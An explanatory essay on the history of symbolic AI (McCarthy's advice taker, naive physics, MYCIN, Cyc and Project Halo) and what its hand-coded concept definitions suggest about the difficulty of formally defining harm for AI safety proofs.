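# What symbolic AI's hand-coded concept definitions teach about formally defining harm

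## What did it mean to define an everyday concept in logic?

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and a program reasons by manipulating them. From the late 1950s on, researchers tried to put everyday concepts and knowledge into formal logic, such as what a container is, what happens when someone spills a glass of water, and what sort of thing can catch a disease. Their systems often did well on the cases the builders had in mind but badly on cases just outside them.

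This history matters again because some AI safety researchers want mathematical proofs that an AI system will do no harm. A proof works on formal statements, so someone must first represent "harm" as a formal symbol and write rules for how that symbol behaves. The proof then guarantees only what follows from those rules. If the rules define harm as bodily injury, a system could be proven harmless and still empty people's bank accounts.

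### A cup, written two ways

A cup will do to introduce the vocabulary. In logic, a *predicate* is a symbol that is true or false of things: Cup(x) is true when x is a cup. An *axiom* is a statement that a formal theory takes as given and reasons from. One kind of axiom is an *explicit definition*, which states conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the concept to apply:

```
Cup(x) ↔ Vessel(x) ∧ OpenTop(x) ∧ ForDrinking(x)
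```

The double arrow means "exactly when" and the wedge means "and". Read from right to left, the definition lets a program conclude that an object is a cup once it has established all three conditions. Read from left to right, it implies that an object that fails any one of them is not a cup. One could therefore replace Cup(x) with the right-hand side everywhere and lose nothing, but Vessel, OpenTop and ForDrinking would still need definitions or axioms of their own.

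It is also a bad definition, because it includes wine glasses and excludes a travel mug with its lid on. Requiring a handle would exclude wine glasses, but it would also exclude paper cups.

The alternative is to write partial axioms, which constrain the predicate without defining it:

```
Cup(x) → Vessel(x)
Cup(x) ∧ DrinksFrom(p, x) → OpenEndUp(x)
Cup(x) ∧ HalfOf(y, x) → ¬Cup(y)
```

The axioms mean that every cup is a vessel, that a cup's open end is up when somebody drinks from it, and that half a cup is not a cup. (The sign ¬ means "not".) The axiom about drinking is based on a real rule. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine article about Cyc, the largest project of this kind, mentions a rule that you hold the open end up when drinking a cup of coffee.

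If a program has the facts that object 17 is a cup and that Ana is drinking from it, these axioms let it derive that the open end is up. From the fact that a puddle is not a vessel, it can derive that a puddle is not a cup. But no amount of information about an object's shape, material and use will let it derive that the object *is* a cup. All three axioms hold in a world with no cups, because each begins with the condition that something is a cup, and nothing there meets it. Facts about vessels and shapes do not change that, so the axioms and those facts together cannot imply that anything is a cup.

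An *ontology* is a formal list of kinds of things and the relations between them. Here the kinds are vessels, people and halves, and the relation is drinking from something. A *knowledge base* is the stored set of assertions that a symbolic system reasons from.

### Which direction a safety proof needs

The same reasoning applies to harm, with the direction reversed. A safety theorem would have roughly this form: for every action *a* that the system can take, ¬Harmful(a). Suppose its authors begin, as most people would, by listing harms:

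```
Kills(a) → Harmful(a)
Steals(a) → Harmful(a)
```

and so on for ten thousand lines. Each line gives a sufficient condition for harm, so a program can use the list to prove that an action is harmful. It can never use the list to prove that an action is harmless. A world in which every action whatsoever is harmful satisfies all ten thousand lines. What the theorem needs is an axiom pointing the other way:

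```
Q(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
```

Here Q is a condition that a program can check, such as "the action moves the robot arm only inside its locked cage". The axiom makes Q a sufficient condition for "not harmful", which is equivalent to making ¬Q a necessary condition for harm. The rest of the proof shows that every action available to the system satisfies Q. That part can be correct even if the axiom is false, since somebody may be inside the cage, and nothing in the proof would reveal this.

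One way to get such an axiom is to add that nothing outside the list is harmful. This turns the list into an explicit definition with ten thousand conditions joined by "or", but a single forgotten harm makes the added clause false. A narrow Q is less ambitious. It may leave many harmless actions unproved, as long as it never classifies a harmful one as harmless. A safety proof therefore doesn't need a full definition, but it does need that one-way guarantee.

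Most commonsense systems were not built to give either. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what his team had entered: nobody eats while asleep; other people's noses are usually visible and their hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. The last example is true and useful, but it would not help anyone tell a table from other furniture. Lenat counted about a million axioms over about 100,000 concepts, or ten axioms per concept on average. Even the assertions that Cyc's builders regarded as definitional tended to be one-way implications. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, give the example "All dogs are mammals", which does not specify which mammals are dogs.

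The builders had a decent reason for this. They wanted a program to draw the inferences that any reader would draw from a sentence, and few of those depend on a definition. Panton and colleagues ask, for example, whether Lincoln was President two months after his assassination. To answer, a program needs the axiom that a President must be alive, but it doesn't need a definition of "President".

Partial axioms of this sort could in principle support a safety proof, because many of them state necessary conditions. From "All harm is harm to somebody," for example, a program can derive that an action affecting nobody is harmless. But such conditions are usually so weak that they prove only trivial actions harmless. Most of Cyc's axioms were also default rules, which hold unless there is a known exception, and a proof that the system *never* does harm cannot rest on a premise about what is usually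 true.

### From the advice taker to naive physics

The idea of giving a machine its knowledge as sentences in logic goes back to John McCarthy, who presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the proposed program, the "advice taker", as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. In the worked example in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The premises put the desk and the car at his home, and the home and the airport in the same county. The program was meant to deduce from these premises and a few rules about walking and driving that he should walk to the car and then drive. Even this first example relied on partial axioms. The paper never defines its main predicate, "at", but gives it an axiom of transitivity: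 if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.

McCarthy's motive was generality. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) recalled thinking in 1958 that a small change in behaviour usually corresponds to a small change in beliefs about the world. Changing a conventional program's behaviour often means rewriting the code, whereas with a logical theory one adds a sentence. The sentences should also be independent of their later use, so that a fact about bacteria could serve a diagnosis program, a cooking program and a program that plans hospital cleaning.

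Patrick Hayes, a British AI researcher, proposed to do this for the physical world on a large scale. In his "Naive Physics Manifesto", circulated in 1978 and published in 1979, he called for what Davis (1998), in *The Naive Physics Perplex*, describes as a formal theory of the entire physical knowledge of ordinary reasoners. "Naive" physics is the physics people use without having studied any. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gives the example of a speaker who knocks a glass of water off the podium. Everybody in the room expects the glass to break and the water to spill within a fraction of a second, and nobody expects the water to splash even ten feet. They don't get this from the equations of fluid flow, because most people do not know them, and those who do lack the input data and could not solve them in time to jump out of the way.

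Because partial axioms constrain a concept's meaning only loosely, Hayes wanted the theory organised in clusters of closely interconnected concepts and axioms. Three axioms about cups are compatible with almost any interpretation of the word. Several hundred axioms relating cups to liquids, supports, hands, tilting and leaking would all be true under far fewer interpretations. The concept would get its meaning from its relations to other concepts, without an explicit definition.

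It was reasonable to try, but by its own supporters' account it did not succeed quickly. Davis recounts that later researchers worked instead on microworlds, each covering a small range of physical phenomena with a theory strong enough to justify commonsense inferences within that range. In 1986, McCarthy conceded that nobody knew how to make a general database of commonsense knowledge that any program could use. The axioms researchers devised kept turning out to apply too narrowly.

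### Expert systems and the rusty car

Meanwhile, a more modest kind of program, the expert system, was succeeding. It was meant to capture a specialist's knowledge of one domain, usually as if-then rules that its builders learned by interviewing the specialist. Many useful tasks turned out to be narrow enough for this. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated that a system needed 50 to 1,000 rules to perform as well as a typical practitioner, and they wrote of thousands of such systems in engineering, geology, finance and other fields.

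MYCIN, the best known of these systems, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a consultation program that questioned the physician, an explanation program that justified the advice, and a third program through which experts updated the knowledge base. McCarthy's *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), the published version of his 1983 paper, reports that MYCIN outscored medical students and practising physicians on its intended cases and matched specialists. McCarthy also examined MYCIN's ontology, meaning the set of entities that its variables range over. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

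The rule format had another limitation, which McCarthy showed by defining a container as sterile when no bacteria can get in and none of those inside are alive. Given two axioms, that heating a container heats the bacteria in it and that a heated bacterium dies, full logic can prove that heating a sealed container sterilises it. Any bacterium in the container is heated and so dies, and since the proof assumes nothing about it except that it is inside, the same holds for all of them. A rule system like MYCIN could apply the definition only to individually named bacteria, and nobody has a list of the bacteria in a jar. A theorem about all the actions an AI system might take has the same form as the theorem about the jar, and it too depends on its axioms being true. Some bacteria form spores that survive boiling, so the axiom about heat is false, and the jar may not be sterile even though the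 proof is valid.

Researchers called expert systems *brittle*. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used the word to mean that the programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. McCarthy added that the programs usually do not recognise their own limitations. Similarly, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge bases often did not state where their knowledge stopped applying. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's knowledge to a high plateau with a cliff at the edge. They thought that people also reach the limits of their expertise, but that people's knowledge is broader and their performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge.

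The stock example is a skin-disease program that examines a rusty car and diagnoses measles. In the version of Panton and colleagues, who credit it to a 1990 book by Lenat and Guha, the "patient" is a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks about spots on the body and is told that they are reddish-brown and no more frequent on the trunk than elsewhere. The story reads much more like an illustration than a real event, though people have often retold it as something that happened. Panton and colleagues name no program, the dialogue depends on "body" and "trunk" naming parts of both cars and people, and in the 1987 telling of Lenat and Feigenbaum a diagnosis program merely "might decide" that a ten-year-old car had measles. In a talk from the same years, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat joked that MYCIN, if asked to help with a broken bicycle, would name the kind of meningitis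 the bicycle most likely had.

McCarthy has a better case, because he names the program and reports its advice, though he prints no transcript. If the user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, so the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. Although cholera was outside the program's intended range, this example is more troubling for anyone hoping to prove that a system does no harm. A specification in MYCIN's own vocabulary could have required a drug that works against every organism entered, and the advice would have met it. Because MYCIN's ontology did not include death, no check written in that vocabulary could have caught the problem.

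The measles diagnosis, by contrast, is easy to fix. Panton and colleagues list the truism "Inanimate objects don't get diseases," and given the fact that a Chevrolet is inanimate, this one axiom blocks the diagnosis. It doesn't require a definition of measles, and it would work equally well for a bicycle or a stained wall without anyone having to foresee those cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that programs needed a vast stock of such general truths to fall back on. They guessed that a writer can assume any reader knows many hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps a few million. Lenat's team had been typing them into Cyc since 1984.

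## How did Cyc represent common sense?

Douglas Lenat began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Two of his earlier programs had used rules of thumb to search for new mathematical concepts and, in one case, for winning fleets in a war game. Each found interesting things for a while and then stopped. Lenat blamed this on the same lack of general knowledge that made expert systems brittle. In 1985, he and two colleagues published a plan to type in this knowledge by hand. They expected this to cure the brittleness and make further knowledge easier to add, until the system could learn by reading.

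### Exceptions that nobody has to list

The 1985 article discusses a rule that an expert might give a medical program: if the doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when x is something people lie about. The usual fix was to attach a list of such things, like illegal drug use or insanity in the family, and revise it whenever social attitudes changed.

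In Cyc, the expert would instead have to explain what kind of thing asking is. Asking is a kind of communication, and the general entries for communication and memory already listed their preconditions: the listener understands the message, the speaker wants to convey it, and the memory is accurate. The medical rule can fail when any of these is false. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to give the true answer, or may remember wrongly. These entries describe people in general, so a program that handles insurance claims could use them too.

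The authors did not think this process would ever finish. The patient may be deaf or the room noisy, and one can always analyse each step in more detail. They expected later exceptions to become less and less likely, which is good enough for a diagnosis program. A proof that the rule never fails would need either a complete list of exceptions or a premise that no exception occurs.

Cyc was meant to learn by reading only later, because understanding text already requires some of the knowledge it would be reading to gain. Lenat illustrated this in 1995 with the sentences *The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence* and *The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence*. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators already. Lenat therefore set out to write the first million axioms by hand. He recalled that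 he and Mary Shepherd started "knowing we had little chance of success".

### From frames to CycL

The team first stored knowledge in *frames*. A frame is a record for one concept, with a slot for each kind of fact about it. An early frame for coke, the fuel, was based on an encyclopedia entry that called it hard, grey and porous. After filling in the slots, the team asked what the entry's writer had taken for granted, such as that burning a fuel uses it up and that nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke were worth more than the coal.

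The Cyc team then moved each fact to the most general frame for which it held. Nearly everything they had written about irrigation ended up under "transporting", so they could add rain quickly afterwards. Encoding what readers infer between sentences took more work. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only if Wellington was still alive and heard the news, and the team also encoded why anybody would have told him.

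Frames were awkward for some ordinary statements. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted" something puts one attitude inside another. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language that extends predicate logic. Two of its relations, isa and genls, hold the ontology together. In slightly simplified notation:

```
(isa Ana Surgeon)
(genls Surgeon Doctor)
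(genls Doctor Person)
```

The relation isa puts an individual in a class, and genls places one class inside a wider one. From (isa Ana Surgeon), (genls Surgeon Doctor) and (genls Doctor Person), a program can conclude that Ana is a doctor and a person. It has to distinguish the two relations because a class can itself be a member of another class. For example, (isa Surgeon Occupation) is true, but Ana is not an occupation.

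CycL also treats events as objects. One could write "John gave Mary a book" as a predicate with three places, but then there would be nowhere to put the date or the reason. Cyc gives the event a name and states facts about it one at a time:

```
(isa Giving1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving1 John)
(recipient Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
```

The date is one more line. This format would suit a theory of harm, since an action can have any number of victims and effects. But as with the list of harms, a missing line doesn't prove anything, because if the knowledge base contains no victim for an action, perhaps nobody has entered one.

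### Noses and hearts in different contexts

In the notation of the previous section, Lenat's example about visible noses and hidden hearts might become a pair of rules:

```
Meets(x, y) → CanSee(x, nose(y))
Meets(x, y) → ¬CanSee(x, heart(y))
```

Cyc's builders originally put every assertion into one common pool and tried to word each one so that it would hold anywhere. But the rule about noses fails in the dark, and the rule about hearts fails during heart surgery. One could add "unless it is dark" to the first rule, but every other rule about seeing would need it too. The team gave up the single pool and assigned each assertion to one or more *microtheories*, bundles of assertions that share the same background assumptions. Lenat lists some of these assumptions for the everyday context, ending with "and so on": the people involved are more or less healthy, sane and sighted, they are not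 babies, and there is enough light.

Suppose that Ana meets Ben in a well-lit office. The everyday microtheory applies, and a program concludes that she can see his nose and cannot see his heart. Then the lights fail. The microtheory for total darkness contains a different rule, that nobody can see anything:

```
¬CanSee(x, z)
```

In one pool, this rule would contradict the rule about noses. In separate microtheories the two do not conflict, because each holds only under its own assumptions. A program may still import the nose rule into the dark context, but it must bring along any assumption that the two contexts do not share:

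```
AdequateLight ∧ Meets(x, y) → CanSee(x, nose(y))
```

The added condition is false in the dark, so the imported rule yields nothing, and the program concludes that Ana cannot see Ben's nose.

Suppose Ana is operating on Ben's heart in excellent light and can see it. Of the assumptions Lenat lists, the one that stops the everyday heart rule from applying here is presumably that the people are more or less healthy. That assumption is too crude, because someone with flu isn't healthy either, yet his heart is still hidden. A healthy volunteer's heart is also visible on an ultrasound screen, even though every listed assumption holds. That case has to fall under the words "and so on", which a program cannot check.

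Microtheories help with proofs because CycL can state a context's assumptions as explicit sentences, whereas expert systems usually left them unstated. They also make proofs harder to apply, because a theorem proved within a microtheory applies to a real robot only if the robot's surroundings meet all the microtheory's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down. The proof does not cover the human judgement of which microtheory to use, and that judgement became difficult as Cyc grew. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some fifty levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained ontologist could need several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

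### Arguments instead of numbers

Every assertion in Cyc originally carried a certainty factor, a number such as 0.99982 for how sure the builders were of it. Lenat's team dropped these numbers except where they had statistics, because they knew only that the probabilities were high. The numbers also made any two rules comparable, so one person's figure for a rule about noses would rank above or below a colleague's figure for a rule about offices, though neither had intended the comparison. Builders of expert systems were already adjusting fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another, and this was unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

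In the replacement scheme, most assertions are true by default, and other assertions rank some of these against each other. For example, the knowledge base can include the assertion that exceptions to the nose rule are more common than exceptions to the heart rule. To answer a question, Cyc collects the arguments for and against and compares them. Suppose Ben is wearing a scarf over his face. The nose rule supports the conclusion that Ana can see his nose, and a rule that cloth hides what is behind it supports the opposite. If the knowledge base ranks the cloth rule higher, Cyc concludes that she can't.

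Conclusions of this kind are provisional. In ordinary logic, adding axioms never invalidates a proof, but here a new fact about a scarf reverses the answer. CycL could mark an assertion as true without exception, and a safety proof could use only premises marked this way, but that would exclude most of the knowledge base.

Dropping the numbers also rules out a weaker guarantee. If a premise really held with probability 0.99982 each time, a system that relied on it a million times could expect about 180 failures, and one could decide whether that was acceptable. A ranking of rules doesn't allow this calculation, but the old certainty factors wouldn't have either, because people had made them up.

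### One language for people, many for the machine

CycL let people write almost anything, which made general reasoning in it slow. To deal with this, Lenat's team separated what the system knows from how it reasons. People write in CycL at what the team called the epistemological level. The program translates each sentence into one or more specialised forms at the heuristic level, where reasoning modules built for particular kinds of question can process them.

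Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and it was supposed to be able to conclude, for example, that surgeons are rarely masons. Writing such a rule for every pair would take something like a million entries. Instead, Cyc's builders wrote about a thousand lines of the form "surgeons are doctors", plus one general assertion that two occupations are unconnected unless one is a special case of the other. To check whether Ana the surgeon is also a mason, a special-purpose module need only follow the genls links upwards from both occupations. If neither leads to the other, it concludes that she probably isn't, without searching through a million unrelated axioms.

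Cyc had two such representations in 1986, each with its own engine, about twenty by 1990, and eventually more than 1,100. The engines post partial results in a shared workspace, where other engines can use them. The most general prover was meant as a last resort, but it was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and Cyc's builders turned it off in 2010.

Cyc's developers had already given up complete inference, the guarantee that the program will eventually find every conclusion that follows from its axioms. If Cyc derives ¬Harmful(a) by valid steps from true axioms, then action *a* is still harmless, however many other conclusions the program has missed. But relying on a failed search is dangerous. If a program finds no derivation of Harmful(a), there may be none, or the engines may have stopped too early. Similarly, failing to find a contradiction does not show that the axioms are consistent,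 and in ordinary logic one can prove anything from inconsistent axioms, including that a lethal action is harmless.

A programming error in any of Cyc's more than a thousand specialised inference engines could produce a false conclusion from true axioms. One remedy is to have the engines write out each derivation in full and have a small, separate program check it. Cyc could display the chain of assertions behind an answer, but the checker would also need an exact rule for every step the engines take.

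### Several theories of time

Lenat's team also made a concession in what the axioms said about time, space, causality and substance. They wrote several small theories of each, meant to cover the common cases together, instead of waiting for the general theories that philosophers had sought for millennia. Cyc had several models of time, for example, each in its own microtheory, with extra axioms to translate between contexts.

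This approach was a sensible way to get a working program, but it is poorly suited to a theorem about *every* action, which must hold in uncommon cases as well as common ones. Harm usually involves causation, and a simple theory might hold that an action caused a death if the victim would otherwise have lived. That works for a push down the stairs. But if two factories each leak enough poison to kill a man, he would still have died if only one had leaked, so under this theory neither leak caused his death. A proof that used the theory could certify a lethal leak as harmless. If the proof also needed a second theory, say of how responsibility passes from a company to its machines, the axioms connecting the two would also have to be correct.

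### Forecasts and results

The 1985 plan had two main phases. First, the team would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Then, from 1988 to 1993, between ten and fifty lightly trained people would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. Most of the entry for tigers, for example, would come from the entry for lions. The team expected this second phase to take about 150 person-years, at a paragraph per person per day.

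The plan also included a test of whether it was working. In 1985 a typical new article required dozens of new commonsense entries. Lenat and his colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, ten more would together require only one new entry. If the rate did not fall, they might see the knowledge base "continuing to explode in size" and would have to find new ways of organising it. This was a good test, but Lenat's 1995 paper does not report the rate.

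The later history comes largely from *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay based on papers, talks, press reports and archived web pages. According to Liu, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha published a midterm report in 1990 in which they said the project was on schedule and expected it to be ready to learn by reading in 1995. Around that time the builders counted a million assertions, estimated that these made up 0.1 per cent of common sense, and thought they needed 10 to 50 per cent, which would mean at least 100 million assertions. Yet a magazine reported in 1991 that Lenat expected to reach the break-even point at about 10 million, so the builders evidently had no firm idea of how much common sense there was.

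By 1995 Cyc had taken a person-century of work, and it again had about a million hand-written axioms. Liu attributes the lack of growth to a rewrite around 1990, after which the staff re-entered the knowledge in a new language. Lenat's paper describes the change of language but doesn't mention any re-entry, so that detail is plausible but unconfirmed. Lenat also considered the number of assertions a misleading measure, for the reason the occupations illustrate. He wrote that Cyc was only then moving towards the transition to learning, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

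Lenat called Cyc more or less done in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), explaining that most of what remained to add was specific to fields such as finance or oncology. The 1985 plan had set a different endpoint, when Cyc would learn on its own from what people had written, which it was still not doing.

Liu gives totals for the whole project of 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Lenat's two papers support only the early plan and the 1995 figures of a million axioms and 100 person-years. Liu also applies the estimate of 150 person-years to both phases, but the 1985 paper gives it for the data-entry staff alone. The later figures rest on what Lenat and his company, Cycorp, told audiences and journalists. These figures are consistent with one another, since they imply about 100,000 dollars per person-year,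 a believable cost for skilled staff.

These figures also allow a rough test of the hope that Cyc would learn by reading. The team produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995, and Liu's totals imply about 15,000 after that. The rate should have risen far more if the program had taken over most of the work. Liu finds that the cost per assertion fell to about a seventh after 2015, but this coincided with Cycorp's turn to commercial projects, and a client's written business rules are much easier to formalise than the reason Wellington was saddened.

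## What could Cyc and other commonsense ontologies do in practice?

Cyc never learned by reading, but a hand-built store of common sense could have been useful in other ways. Few outsiders tested it, and their tests are most informative about how such systems fail. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, suggests asking why Cyc fails to draw a given commonsense inference. The knowledge may be missing. If it is present, the inference methods may be too weak, the computation may take too long, or the program may prefer an invalid answer.

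For a safety proof, a false axiom is a more serious failure than a missing axiom or a slow prover, because the prover may still produce a proof that relies on it. The other two failures usually result in no proof, which is a nuisance but misleads only people who take a failed search for harm as evidence of safety.

### Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994. He had prepared a list of questions but hardly used it, because the questions were far beyond the system. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message about Pratt's report, lists some of the gaps Pratt found. Cyc contained the relative sizes of all the planets but not their actual sizes. It recorded that the Earth has an atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue. It classed bread as food, but nothing in it implied that bread is not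 a drink.

One axiom would have settled the matter of bread:

```
Food(x) → ¬Drink(x)
```

The axiom would have settled the cases of rice and cheese too, so it is odd that nobody had entered it. But it may not hold for soup and milkshakes, so Cyc's builders could safely have added it only as a default rule. General axioms fill gaps with the least effort, but they also make it easy to introduce falsehoods.

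A more serious gap, by Finney's account, was that nothing in Cyc connected hunger with starvation, although it contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation. A program could conclude that a prisoner without food would be hungry, but not that he might die. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) quotes Pratt complaining that Cyc included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that you die without food. This differs slightly from Finney's version, though the missing link would explain both. If somebody had used this knowledge base to screen out lethal plans, a plan to withhold food could have passed.

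One short session is not much evidence, and Cyc kept growing. Finney put it at about half a million rules in 1994 and 1.4 million assertions in 2001, but he doubted that a threefold increase would have changed Pratt's impression much. Cyc's early size is also uncertain. Whitten's *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (1996) gives about 400,000 "significant assertions" in text from 1995, but Lenat counted a million axioms that year. They were presumably counting different things.

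Finney could find no sign that Cycorp had invited another outsider to repeat the exercise. He also discussed a better result from 1998, when the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of data and then a series of strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc outscored all the others combined. Finney thought both results could be right. Cyc was good at combining facts once somebody had entered them, and in the Pentagon's test Cycorp's staff could enter the relevant material first, whereas nobody had prepared for the things Pratt asked about.

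### A chemistry exam

Project Halo allowed a fairer comparison by testing rival systems on unseen questions, with independent graders. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began the six-month pilot in 2002. It hired teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise, and gave each four months to formalise the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan chose the pages partly because they did not require reasoning about uncertainty or reading diagrams.

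Vulcan then locked the systems on its own servers and released the exam. It had 100 questions, with 168 parts that counted separately, in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) test that American high-school students take for college credit. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations added no information. Three chemistry professors graded each answer once for correctness and once for its explanation.

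The table combines the running times with the scores in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (2004), by Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues. Most of these researchers were on the SRI team.

| Team | Correctness | Explanation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | about 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | about 2 hours |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | over 12 hours |

SRI's score corresponds to 3 on the AP test's five-point scale, slightly above the average student's 2.82. Barker and colleagues note that the comparison is only approximate, since the exam covered a fraction of the syllabus and had no penalty for wrong answers. The systems also relied on people to do the reading. Still, Vulcan had deliberately set a standard it thought the systems might not meet, and they did better than it expected.

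One reason they did well is that chemistry has many terms with usable definitions. One exam question asked what happens when nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide are mixed. SRI's program first classified both as ionic compounds, and therefore classified the reaction as one in which the two compounds swap partners. The products had to be nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. A table in the textbook lists nickel hydroxide as insoluble, and the program then applied a definition that looks roughly like this:

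```
Precipitate(x) ↔ ProductOfReaction(x) ∧ Insoluble(x)
```

It correctly concluded that nickel hydroxide would precipitate. Unlike the partial axioms about cups, this definition lets a program recognise a precipitate from other facts.

The definition is wrong in general. Burning magnesium leaves a white ash of magnesium oxide, which barely dissolves in water, but chemists don't call it a precipitate because it didn't separate out of a liquid. The error hardly matters in 70 pages that are mostly about solutions. But SRI did lose marks because of a similar assumption. Its engineers had assumed that any question requiring an ionic equation was about chemicals in solution, and one exam question was about a chemical heated to 300°C.

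### Where the marks went

The SRI team's most instructive mistake was an axiom that only cations, which are positively charged ions, can be Lewis acids:

```
LewisAcid(x) → Cation(x)
```

Barker and colleagues say that any chemist would recognise this axiom as false. Boron trifluoride is a standard Lewis acid and has no charge. From the axiom and the fact that boron trifluoride isn't a cation, a program can validly prove that boron trifluoride is not a Lewis acid. The axiom makes being a cation a necessary condition for being a Lewis acid, and a proof of ¬Harmful(a) likewise relies on premises that state necessary conditions for harm. If somebody wrote that only people now alive can be harmed, a program could prove that it is harmless to bury waste that will poison people born next century.

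The engineers made this mistake because they were not chemists. SRI employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws. But the knowledge engineers who turned the summary into axioms sometimes misunderstood it. The other two teams relied on knowledge engineers alone, and later said they would use chemists if they did it again.

All three systems also failed a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It gave the acid's equilibrium constant as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and its concentration as 10⁻⁵, and asked for the pH and whether the value was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root to get the concentration of hydrogen ions:

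```
√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4
```

A pH above 7 means that the solution is basic, but adding an acid to pure water can't make it basic. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, and in a solution this dilute they outnumber the acid's. Including them gives a pH just below 7:

```
√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, so pH ≈ 6.97
```

A program that applies the shortcut without checking how dilute the acid is will get a wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. A student can notice the mistake because she also knows that acids have a pH below 7, which contradicts the result. Overlapping axioms can expose a false one in the same way, if the program checks for contradictions. This is a practical argument for the dense clusters of axioms that Hayes wanted, and it would also apply to a theory of harm.

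The systems also lost marks because their inference was weak. All three failed a question about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of the formula. They contained the necessary knowledge but had no method for comparing two concepts and stating how they differ.

Cycorp's result is the most relevant here, because its system drew on thousands of concepts from Cyc and its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either rival's. The team could not show any measurable benefit from this. SRI did clearly better on the exam questions that went slightly beyond the syllabus and called for a little common sense. Cycorp lost some marks because of how its program answered multiple-choice questions rather than because of its chemistry. The program looked for an option it could prove right and, failing that, for options it could prove wrong. It sometimes returned several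 letters, and the graders gave no credit for those answers.

Cycorp's system, with its large knowledge base, was also slow. Its run crashed once and continued until time ran out. When the teams later repeated the exam with improved versions, Ontoprise's system needed 9 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. The difference in the size of their knowledge bases explains part of this gap. So for Cyc, Halo is mainly evidence of trouble finding and using the relevant knowledge.

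The share of failures due to each cause is hard to determine. The teams had agreed on a classification of failures before the exam, and afterwards they tried to assign every lost mark to a category. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) found in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* that the categories needed to be finer and more precise. Many failures also had more than one plausible cause. For example, a missing exception is a gap in the knowledge base, but it also makes the rule false as written.

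Davis presumes that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, because people wrote them by hand. Halo is a reason for some doubt, since people also wrote its axiom about Lewis acids by hand. Davis raises the subtler possibility that different authors use the same symbol in slightly different senses. One author might use Person for living people and write that every person has a heartbeat, while another uses it for anyone who has ever lived and writes that Lincoln is a person. Together these assertions imply that Lincoln has a heartbeat, but reading them one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is true as its author meant it.

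The work was also expensive, at roughly 10,000 dollars per page for each team. SRI spent about 28 person-months, or around eight working days per page. That is close to the paragraph per person per day that Lenat's team had planned in 1985, so two decades of better tools had not made encoding much faster.

### Paying customers

Whitten describes pilot applications of Cyc from the mid-1990s that searched several incompatible databases together and retrieved pictures by their captions. Commonsense knowledge is useful for both tasks. For example, someone searching for pictures of sad people would probably want to see one whose caption mentions a man at a funeral, even if the caption doesn't include the word "sad". The project's sponsors included Apple, Kodak, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

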